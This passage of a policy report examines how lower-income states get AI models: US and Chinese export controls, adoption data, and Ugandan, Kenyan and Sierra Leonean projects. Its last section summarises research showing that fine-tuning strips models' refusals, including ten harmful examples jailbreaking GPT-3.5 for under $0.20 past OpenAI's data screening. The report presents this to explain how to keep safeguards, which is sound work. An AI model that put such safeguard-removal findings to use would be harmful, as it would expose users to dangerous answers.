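Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The Export Administration Regulations let the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. This notice, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, can stay confidential. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible, told Congress in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

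The military-intelligence provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners everywhere, which Mayer Brown describes as unprecedented. The department had also never treated access to a running model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power.

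Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar case from the regulations, arguing that access is not an export because users receive the model's answers but never see its weights. The government could reply that users can train a copycat model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. The essay responds that foreigners can also reverse-engineer compiled software, with difficulty, yet the regulations do not treat giving it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

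A foreign ministry would gain little from winning such a case, because a lawsuit takes far longer than 19 days. Published weights have firmer legal protection, because the regulations exclude software that its developer has already distributed widely. Transferring secret weights, by contrast, is the clearest example of exporting a model.

### Country tiers in 2025 and approved customers in 2026

The Biden administration had tried a more systematic approach. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, put export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but not on open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how it also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies got preferential access, countries under US arms embargoes faced a near-total ban, and all others faced caps on imported computing power.

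All eighteen allies were high-income. India, Nigeria and Malawi were in the middle tier, while Afghanistan, Somalia and South Sudan were among the embargoed countries. The caps would have mattered more to India than to Malawi, because orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips did not count towards them, and a ministry might want only 16. The controls on weights could have affected smaller states more. An American company would have needed a licence to run its best closed model in a data centre in Kenya, but anyone in Nairobi could still have downloaded Llama. The Trump administration rescinded the framework in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

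By the summer of 2026, the US government was influencing access to AI models case by case. The Center for American Progress recounts that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and got clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. The following week, two people told CNBC that the administration would decide which organisations could use the newest models first. One of them said a new government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, called Gold Eagle, would approve those organisations. A White House official denied this and said companies alone decide when and to whom they release models. Both accounts are in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

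If CNBC's sources are right, a lower-income state that wants early access has to get onto a list drawn up in Washington. Waiting two weeks for GPT-5.6 makes no difference to a service that answers questions about farming, but it matters more to a central bank or an electricity company if attackers get a comparable model first. Woodward and Rogoyski also expect the United States to attach conditions to access. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American technology, even though it had far more money to bargain with than Senegal has.

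### Unsupported countries, payments and changed terms

Companies also block users for their own reasons. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, people in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe could not register because neither country was on its list of supported countries. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported countries, most visibly China. Companies can change these lists without consulting the affected governments.

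People in a supported country may still have trouble paying. In 2022, Nigerian banks cut the limit on foreign spending with naira cards to $20 a month, and some later stopped such payments. ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month before tax, so a single subscription used up the allowance. Banks began to restore foreign payments in 2025. A ministry can usually pay by other means, but the small firms and students who might build on its work often cannot.

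Terms also change from one model to the next. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. A health ministry in a country that forbids storing patients' records abroad might have to stay on an older model or stop using the service. Anthropic included Fable in its subscriptions only until 7 July, after which users had to buy credits. When Fable's filter blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. All of this is normal for a commercial service, and some of it makes the service safer, but customers have no say in it.

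### What free services and government agreements guarantee

Closed services remain a good offer for many lower-income states, and some are free. OpenAI began giving users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, in November 2025. Google offered university students in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and several other African countries a free year of its AI Pro plan. Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2026, covering health, education and other public services. Anthropic says Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries.

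A teacher in Kigali with a free account for a closed model has a better general assistant than any model Rwanda's government could afford to host. Refusing that access would be hard to justify for work that isn't sensitive and could stop for a few weeks without harm.

These agreements mostly guarantee a price for a limited time. The first free years in India were due to end in November 2026. A memorandum of understanding usually creates no duty that a court would enforce. Even a binding contract would not have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey its own government's order first, and the order had no exemption for foreign governments with agreements. Rwanda's teachers could have kept using older Claude models, but only because Lutnick had left those models out of the order.

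Companies have a reason to resist such orders because a growing share of their revenue comes from outside the United States. This protects India, a very large market, more than Malawi, and people on free plans bring in no revenue. The US government also wants other countries to build on American AI, and *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) argues that the order worked against that aim. A promise that bound both the government and the company would offer more protection, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to negotiate for one.

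### What a downloaded copy protects

An article from CEPA, an American think tank, argues that open models are attractive because no country can suddenly ban their use. That is true of a model file stored on a ministry's own disk, but a working service needs more than the file.

| What the state relies on | Who can withhold it | What a saved copy is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The weights themselves | Nobody abroad | Full protection |
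| A site for downloading weights | The site, or its government | Full protection, if the state saved the copy in time |
| A hosting company | The host, or its government | The state can take the same model to another host |
| Accelerators | The manufacturer, the cloud company or the US government | None for new chips, but chips already installed keep running |
| The right to use the model | The developer, within the licence | The model still runs, but perhaps unlawfully |
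| Better models in future | The developer, or its government | None |

Saving a model's weights costs very little. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes and fit on a disk that costs a few hundred dollars at most. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the capacity to run them, rather than count on a download site staying open. Their advice applies particularly to Chinese models, because the US government has considered restricting access to them and many hosts and download sites are American.

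The main expense of open weights is running them. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that open releases place the cost of computing on the countries that use them. Keeping 16 accelerators on standby in case a closed service fails would cost about $420,000 a year, at $3 an hour each. Renting them only during a 19-day interruption would cost about $22,000, but many other customers might want the chips then too, and the cloud company might be subject to the same government as the closed service. Renting in an emergency also works only if the engineers have practised. A team loading Kimi K3 for the first time could lose days to the kind of software faults that its early users met.

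The whole plan is affordable for a small model. A single accelerator at $1 an hour costs $456 for 19 days, and a ministry could leave it on all year for $8,760. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that inference capacity under national control would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars, but their estimate is for permanent infrastructure for government and critical services. A small state could start by protecting one or two essential services.

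Licences give less control over open-weight models than chips do. Nigeria's model depends on Meta's Llama 3 licence, which Meta can end if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the files. Meta would struggle to enforce this against a ministry operating in its own country, but a commercial host or a foreign donor would be more cautious about breaking the terms. Some developers also now want a share of the revenue when other companies host their models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Alibaba asks for this with its Qwen 3.8 models, following Moonshot. Such terms make hosted copies more expensive and give developers some power over the hosts that states must fall back on if they cannot run a large model themselves.

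The value of a saved copy also depends on what it is used for. A model that translates clinic leaflets into Chichewa will do that as well in three years as it does today, but one that defends a bank's network will become less effective because attackers will have newer models. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs and reviewing code, does not need a leading model. They still describe an older model as "a floor, not parity" and regard access to the best closed models as a security question even for states that hold open weights.

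### China's draft export controls

Open weights offer the least protection against losing the supply of new open-weight models, most of which now come from China. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. The talks covered both closed and open models, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

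On 16 October, the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Companies had to start registering certain transfers abroad the same day, although consultation on the draft ran until 15 November (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). According to a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, the rules would cover large models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, have more than 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's ten most capable (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). Models trained on what the government classes as "important data" would face restrictions at any size, and models trained on "core data" could not leave China.

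Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is over the limit. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so existing copies are safe, as they were under the American rule of 2025. A successor of the same size would need government permission. The ministry promises a simpler licence for open-source exports, and the account reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. So far the government appears to be requiring approval rather than imposing a ban, though it could start refusing approval.

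The models that lower-income states can host themselves are far below these limits. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text. A model that uses all of its 30 billion parameters for every token would therefore reach 10²⁶ calculations only after training on about 556 trillion tokens, about 15 times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. A developer could also use a large model that it keeps private to help train a small one that it releases.

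*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that China's draft distinguishes between using a Chinese model online and putting it on servers abroad. The draft would control the transfer of weights but leave access to restricted models open through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The United States, by contrast, cut off access to a running service in June. If China made large models hard to download but easy to use online, foreign ministries would move towards services that run on Chinese developers' terms, where the operator can see their traffic and Beijing could later cut them off.

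Webster, writing before the draft, saw several reasons for Beijing to keep allowing open releases. These releases bring Chinese companies attention, investment and customers, and they undercut expensive American rivals. Chinese developers also trail American ones, so officials can expect new dangers to appear in the United States first. A serious cyberattack or biological incident involving a Chinese model could change their minds. A company may also close a model for purely commercial reasons, which Webster considers the most likely explanation for Alibaba's decision to keep the strongest Qwen 3.6 model on its own service. Alibaba resumed releasing weights with Qwen 3.8, but a state that had planned around Qwen 3.6 would have had to wait or choose another developer.

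### Lessons from encryption and satellite navigation

Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with two older technologies that the United States tried to control. In the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers shared the code, and industry lobbied against the rules. By 2000, the government had largely dismantled them. The usual lesson is that export controls work badly on software that people can copy for almost nothing.

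This supports the case for open weights, but more for small models than for large ones. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters runs on any office computer, as encryption programs did. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of the largest accelerators, and the US government can still control their export. A leading model also falls behind within months, whereas a good encryption method stays useful for decades.

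The other comparison is with GPS, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately made less accurate until 2000. Afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo and China to build BeiDou, while Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies will pay to duplicate a system that one state controls.

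Lower-income states gained from the competition between satellite navigation systems, although none of them built a global system of its own. A cheap phone in Lilongwe can now use signals from several systems, so if one government switched its signal off, the phone could still find its position from the others. Open-weight models would offer similar protection if developers in several countries kept releasing good ones. The small models that lower-income states can host already offer nearly this much protection, as the developer of Uganda's Sunflower showed by moving from a Chinese base model to an American one. The largest open models offer much less, because most of them come from companies under the Chinese government's authority.

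## What governments, firms and developers actually use

Most people who use AI in lower-income countries use a chatbot run by a foreign company and never handle a model's weights. Developers who build products and officials who work with medical records or tax files choose AI for different reasons, so evidence about chatbots is a poor guide to what they use. The most widely quoted figures in this debate are Microsoft's estimates for the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, although commentators often treat them as evidence about open weights.

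### How Microsoft estimates AI use

According to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), 14.1% of working-age people in the Global South used a generative AI product in the second half of 2025, compared with 24.7% in the Global North. The gap had widened by March 2026, when the figures were 15.4% and 27.5% (Microsoft, *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026).

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the method. They start with Windows computers whose users let Microsoft collect diagnostic data, and count visits to 19 AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They leave out people who use the computer for less than 90 minutes a month. Then they scale the result up to the whole working-age population:

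AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The researchers calculate the mobile factor from each country's ratio of phone to computer traffic, assuming that AI use splits between the two as other internet use does. They also subtract an estimate of the number of people who use AI on both.

This works better in Norway than in Ethiopia, where far fewer people own a computer. Microsoft had too little Ethiopian data for a national estimate, so it pooled Ethiopia with seven other countries, including Uganda and Tanzania, and gave all eight the same figure of 6.8% for the second half of 2025. Pooling can produce odd results. In Misra and colleagues' table, 55% of internet users in Burundi use AI, compared with 46% in Norway.

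*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2025), a World Bank paper, gives much lower numbers, based on website traffic estimates from the analytics company Semrush. It found that in April 2025 only 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT, against 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 24% in high-income ones. ChatGPT had 77% of the traffic to the 60 most visited AI tools, so including the others would still leave the low-income figure far below Microsoft's. Website traffic misses some use through phone apps and other software, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the number of AI users in a country like Ethiopia is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

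Estimates of each chatbot's market share are probably more reliable than estimates of total use, because scaling errors inflate or shrink the figures for every service by the same proportion. The exception would be if phone users favour different chatbots from computer users.

### DeepSeek's share in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe

Microsoft published exact market shares for DeepSeek in only four countries, none of them lower-income: 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. For the rest of the world, it published a shaded map that gives each country a range, such as 11–15% or 16–20%.

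Journalists then reported conflicting figures for DeepSeek's market share in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. The Financial Times story *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) put it at 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. Republic World (2026) put it between 11% and 14% in both countries, as well as in Uganda and Niger. Both credited Microsoft, but Microsoft's report gives no exact figure for either country, and the two accounts would fall into neighbouring ranges on its map. We can safely say only that DeepSeek had between a tenth and a fifth of each market.

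The Financial Times chart of DeepSeek's ten largest market shares includes Ethiopia and Eritrea but not Uganda. If Microsoft had used its pooled East African data, all three countries would have had the same share. Microsoft therefore seems to have calculated separate shares from national samples that its own researchers considered too small to estimate AI use in general.

These are also shares of a small market. Microsoft doesn't define "market share", but if it means share of users, between 0.7% and 1.2% of working-age Ethiopians used DeepSeek.

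### Why DeepSeek does well in some countries

DeepSeek's share is highest where American companies offer little or nothing. Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran and Syria all face American sanctions or other limits on foreign technology, so its high share there mainly reflects a lack of competitors. Microsoft warns that its data from Russia and Iran are limited. Ethiopia and Zimbabwe faced milder limits, since OpenAI left both off its list of supported countries when it launched ChatGPT. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card.

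Chinese phone makers may also have helped DeepSeek spread. Desmarais, in *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, writes that DeepSeek is the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies, citing Microsoft. The report itself describes a broader effort, in which Huawei and others promoted DeepSeek in Africa through partnerships and built it into telecom services. People who open the chatbot that came with their phone have not chosen an open-weight model. Microsoft's method is also badly suited to measuring the phone makers' effect, because it starts from Windows computers.

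Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells its own assistant, Copilot, has invested heavily in OpenAI, and rents out data centres. Its president, Brad Smith, used the findings to argue that development banks should help pay for data centres and electricity in Africa because Chinese subsidies let DeepSeek undercut American companies. Microsoft's interest does not make the estimates wrong, but outsiders cannot check the data from users' computers. Bright Simons of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, told the Financial Times that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to establish whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa.

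The figures would be a poor measure of open-weight use even if they were exact, because DeepSeek's chatbot is a hosted service. The company receives every question and can block a country, as OpenAI can. Italy, Denmark and the Czech Republic barred government agencies from using DeepSeek because of data security concerns. A ministry that runs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek R1 on its own server sends no data to China.

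### ChatGPT and Gemini in the same markets

If DeepSeek has at most a fifth of the market in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe, other chatbots have at least four-fifths. Direct figures for closed services in those two countries are scarce, but Voronoi (2026), a chart-sharing site, relays the analytics company Statcounter's market shares for Africa as a whole in February 2026: 79.2% for ChatGPT, 8.83% for Gemini, 5.79% for Copilot and 0.01% for DeepSeek.

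The last of these is almost certainly far too low. Statcounter (2026) counts the visits that chatbots send to other websites, so a chatbot that seldom provides links hardly registers. It put DeepSeek's worldwide share at 0.02% in March 2026. Similarweb, which measures visits to the chatbots themselves, put it at 3.2% in February, 160 times as high, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*. Statcounter's African figures therefore cannot refute Microsoft's, though they support the view that ChatGPT is well ahead of Gemini.

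ChatGPT still leads worldwide, though its lead has narrowed since then. It had 56.6% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots in October 2026, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). It led in 16 of the 18 countries that the marketing firm lists besides the United States. Gemini led in Italy and DeepSeek in China.

Closed services already have many users in poorer countries. In mid-2025, middle-income countries accounted for over 40% of visits to ChatGPT, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Within that group, India, Brazil, Viet Nam and Indonesia used it most, but only India is now a lower-income state.

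Closed services may extend their lead as their models get better at local languages. Microsoft attributes part of Asia's recent growth in AI use to models that handle local languages better. In South Korea, use of ChatGPT surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. The multilingual test that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Hausa or Chichewa, so Swahili speakers in Kenya may benefit sooner than Chichewa speakers in Malawi.

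### What download and derivative counts measure

Many developers download open-weight models from the website Hugging Face and upload their own versions there. Munga cites a count of more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, compared with 83,000 from Google's open models. A derived model is any model made from another, for instance by fine-tuning or compressing it. Many are compressed copies or experiments, and one person can upload dozens. The count shows that developers around the world like working with Qwen, but not how many products use it or whether any of those products serve people in Uganda.

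Download counts have similar problems. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's full download history from June 2020 to August 2025. It counted at most one download of a model per user per day and ignored models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Some software still distorted the results. For example, vLLM, a program for serving models, automatically downloads an old Meta model called OPT-125M to test itself, so that model's count includes people who never use it. Download counts can also understate use, because a ministry that downloads a model once and copies it to twenty servers is counted once.

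Among models less than a year old, those from Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads and those from American developers for 15.8%. More than half of downloads went to models from individuals and online groups with no clear nationality, many of whom repackage models from the big companies. India, with 3.4%, was the only lower-income state in the top ten. These figures count downloads by the developer's country and don't show where people downloaded the models.

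### How often scientists choose open weights

Hugging Face counts cannot show how open-weight models compare with closed ones, because closed models can't be downloaded there. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) compares the two in scientific research. Dunivin searched 21 million articles for the names of language models, then used trained classifiers to separate papers whose authors had used a model from papers that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

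Papers that used only one family of models are the most useful group because they show which family researchers pick when they have to choose one. OpenAI's GPT family fell from 80.9% of these papers in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. By then, open-weight families had reached 44.0%, including 22.0% for Qwen.

Much of that growth came from China. After adjusting for date and research field, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of 2026 papers with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model and 15.0% used another open-weight model. For papers with no visible link to China, the figures were 9.2% and 18.5%, for a total of about 28%, while the other 72% or so used closed models. The true open-weight share outside China may be somewhat higher, because he could identify authors' countries for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone.

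He did not sort papers by national income, so the results for Nigeria or Bangladesh could be quite different. Open weights also let other researchers rerun an experiment on the same file years later, which gives scientists a reason to prefer them that a company selling a farming app doesn't have. Even so, most of the papers without a Chinese link used closed models.

### Closed models can now be cheaper

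Simons told the Financial Times that Africans "can't afford very expensive solutions apart from open source" and so must use Llama or Chinese models. This argument was stronger when all closed models were expensive. Momentic lists Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At four input tokens for every output token, that averages $0.18 per million, one-thirtieth of the price of Kimi K3 on the same mix. A small self-hosted model would cost more, about $0.28 per million tokens, even on a rented accelerator running at full capacity all month, and that excludes the cost of an engineer.

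A developer who needs a general assistant in English or French may find that the cheapest good option is a closed model. Open-weight models remain attractive to developers who need to train a model in a language that closed models handle badly, run it offline, or keep data on their own premises. Some developers also want to be sure nobody else can change the model they rely on.

### Uganda's Sunflower

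Sunflower, the Ugandan model that moved from a Chinese base to an American one, is a good example of a project that needed to teach a model new languages. Sunbird AI, a nonprofit in Kampala, released versions with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters in 2025. They translate, summarise and answer questions in about 30 Ugandan languages. The big companies have neglected most of these languages because each has relatively few speakers.

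Sunbird built both versions on Qwen 3. Alibaba offered Qwen 3 in those two sizes, had trained it on text in 119 languages and dialects, and released it under a licence that lets anyone modify and sell it. Those features would have suited Sunbird, and none of them depends on Alibaba being Chinese.

For newer work, Sunbird switched from Alibaba's Qwen to Google's open-weight Gemma. According to Munga, Gemma's smaller models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run, and they fit on phones. Munga adds that developers can train them on speech as well as text, which matters where many people can't read.

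Sunbird could switch base models because its most valuable asset was probably its collection of text and recordings in Ugandan languages. It could train a new base model on that data, though it had to pay for the training again. A developer who had kept only the finished model would have found switching much harder.

### Closed models in Kenya and Sierra Leone

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, instead uses a model hosted by OpenAI, GPT-4o, so it needs no accelerators. Penda's AI Consult tool uses the model to check clinicians' notes and decisions during a visit and warn them of possible mistakes. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI published a study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI had an interest in that result, though independent doctors rated the visits.

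Penda chose a closed model even though medical information is highly sensitive. Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit that answers pregnant women's text messages, instead fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 2 in Swahili. Both organisations work in Kenya under the same data protection law, but Penda needed strong medical reasoning in English, while Jacaranda needed a model that could handle the way Kenyan women write about pregnancy in Swahili.

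In Sierra Leone, a low-income state, teachers used a WhatsApp chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, studied 40,350 questions that 469 teachers sent over 17 months. They put the total cost at $0.30 per thousand answers, compared with $2.41 in mobile data alone to load a thousand web search results. At that price, a million answers cost $300, less than half the monthly rent of the cheapest accelerator in the earlier calculations. The service would gain little from self-hosting unless OpenAI raised its prices or withdrew.

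### Governments and sensitive work

Governments rarely announce which models they use to process tax files or police reports, so the evidence for sensitive work is thin. The clearest example of open weights in such work is Malawi's emergency line, which processes calls on servers inside the country. Nigeria's communications ministry also chose open weights, but it published a general language model for others to build on, which doesn't show that the ministry uses one on confidential records.

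India shows why a government might end up using open weights without having planned to. In February 2025, Reuters reported that the finance ministry had told its staff the month before not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices, because the services could expose confidential documents. The order treated a closed American service and a hosted open Chinese model as the same risk, which is correct for data confidentiality. Officials who still want to use AI on such documents need a model that runs on machines the government controls, and for most lower-income states that means a downloaded one.

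For less sensitive work, governments use whatever is convenient. Indian authorities used Llama in a chatbot for pilgrims at the 2025 Maha Kumbh festival, and the national translation platform Bhashini let it work in 11 languages. Questions about routes and bathing dates need little protection, so a closed service could have answered them too. Rwanda's government accepted a foreign host for at least some public work when it signed its agreement with Anthropic, although the agreement doesn't show that ministries send Anthropic confidential files.

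Whether a model is open-weight or closed may matter less than the obstacles a project faces. New America's *Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026) examines what helps or hinders AI projects in the Global South besides technical capability. A ministry without reliable power, an engineer or second-year funding can fail with either type of model.

### From American suppliers to Chinese ones

Munga reports that many African developers have turned to Chinese open-weight models, but argues that they are taking the best offer available rather than "choosing China", and would take an American model if it were better. Sunbird took an American model for that reason. The scientific papers also support this view, since authors without a visible link to China chose open models from other countries twice as often as Chinese ones.

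Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, agrees that price drives this trend but says that Chinese subsidies keep the price low. He warns that AI systems that do not reflect democratic values may spread. If he is right about the subsidies, users of DeepSeek's app could face higher prices once they end, though developers who have already downloaded Qwen would not.

Users can keep their data from a model's developer by running the model themselves, but they cannot as easily remove the values trained into it. Alibaba's Qwen, for example, tends to avoid subjects that Chinese censors restrict, even when it runs on a user's own hardware. This matters a good deal for a history tutor or a news service, though hardly at all for translating a leaflet about malaria. A government should test for it before putting the model in schools.

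The strongest reason for concern is that there may be fewer alternatives to Chinese models in future. Munga's argument depends on American or European companies continuing to release competitive open-weight models. Among papers that used a single model family, Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in the first half of 2026, and the French company Mistral had only 0.8%. Chinese models made up about 60% of all open-weight choices. Dunivin concludes that scientists who move from GPT to Qwen or DeepSeek are spreading their dependence without ending it.

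How much control people gain by switching to a Chinese model depends on which product they choose. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for DeepSeek's app only swaps an American host for a Chinese one. A developer who replaces a closed service with downloaded Qwen weights depends on China only for the next version. A ministry can cheaply preserve its ability to switch models by storing its training data and its own test questions, and using them to train and test a second base model every year or so.

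### Whether open weights are each group's main route

Most people who use chatbots use ChatGPT or another closed service. Even in the African countries where DeepSeek, which releases open-weight models, is most popular, most users choose something else. Those who use DeepSeek rely on a hosted service, so they don't get the protection that a downloaded copy gives.

Developers' choice of model depends on what they are building. Those who build models for neglected languages or software that must run offline mainly use open weights, as Sunbird does. For general products, cheap closed models are at least as good, and Penda and the Sierra Leonean teachers' service used them successfully. No available count shows which kind of model most developers in lower-income countries use, so the data do not establish the claim that they have largely moved to Chinese open weights.

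Governments that refuse to send sensitive data abroad have hardly any alternative to open weights. But very few lower-income states have publicly used an open-weight model on such data. For now, they rely on open weights mostly as an option they could use if needed.

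## How local fine-tuning weakens safeguards and what can preserve them

A government that adopts an open-weight model will usually have to fine-tune it for its own languages. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if every training example is harmless, and refusals already tend to be less reliable in languages like Yoruba. A small team can undo much of this accidental damage at low cost, but it can't stop other people from deliberately removing a model's safeguards.

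### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Accidental loss of safeguards happens when a team trains a model on ordinary local data, such as farming questions in Hausa, and the model then answers dangerous requests it used to refuse. The team may not notice, because the model still performs its main task well. Deliberate removal means training a model to stop refusing such requests.

To keep a model safe, a team can add safety examples to its data, run a filter and test the result, but someone who wants an unsafe model will skip these steps. That person can also start from Llama or Qwen directly, so Nigeria's model adds little to the risk of deliberate misuse, apart from its better Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. When fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident, it mostly affects the people who use a ministry's own service. For example, a homework chatbot might start telling a pupil how to hurt himself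 if he asks.

### The 2023 experiments on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of loss on Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers. They collected 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, based on the uses that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated 5 before and after fine-tuning.

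| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Llama-2-7b-Chat (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| A common set of harmless instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| A second harmless set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures vary because the researchers gave the models different standing instructions with each dataset. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards much less than fine-tuning on harmful data, but it still raised Llama 2's rate of seriously harmful answers from about one in 300 to one in six.

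GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, did no better than the open one. Fine-tuning it on ten openly harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate to 88.8% and cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's checks on customers' training data did not catch any of the attacks. Restricting downloads would leave the underlying weakness in place, as Gomes concludes, because most commercial developers also offer fine-tuning. But a closed developer can do more about the weakness than an open one, by screening the data better, testing the fine-tuned model and closing the customer's account. Qi and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI before publication so that it could improve its defences.

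The law does little to fill this gap. Under European Union guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count as significant.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights so that the answers in the training set become more likely. In a set of harmless instructions, the right answer is nearly always to help, so training on it doesn't reinforce refusals and the model can become readier to help with everything. Qi and colleagues suggested that this might happen because the model forgets its safety training, or because training it to be more helpful works directly against refusing.

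Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether models lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

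The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using activity at the end of the user's request, the classifier still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. But in the versions with weakened refusals, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when applied to activity just before the answer began. This suggests that the fine-tuned models still carry the information that a request is harmful, but that this information has less effect on the answer. If so, a team restoring refusals would not need to teach the model again what is dangerous.

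The choice of training data also affects how much fine-tuning weakens safeguards. When the seven main models were fine-tuned with LoRA, a cheap method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, three sets of general instructions weakened refusals in 54 of 63 cases. Maths problems and medical exam questions weakened them in only 3 of 42 cases, all involving the same model trained on maths problems. A ministry that trains a model for one narrow task may therefore weaken its safeguards less than one that trains a general assistant.

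Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, weakened safeguards more than LoRA did. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that Nigeria used, complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After training on general instructions, it complied with 34% to 59% with LoRA and 54% to 84% with full fine-tuning. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but a different random starting point, the results differed by up to 26 points. A team that reuses last year's training method therefore can't assume that the new model will be as safe as the old one.

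### Models adapted to other languages

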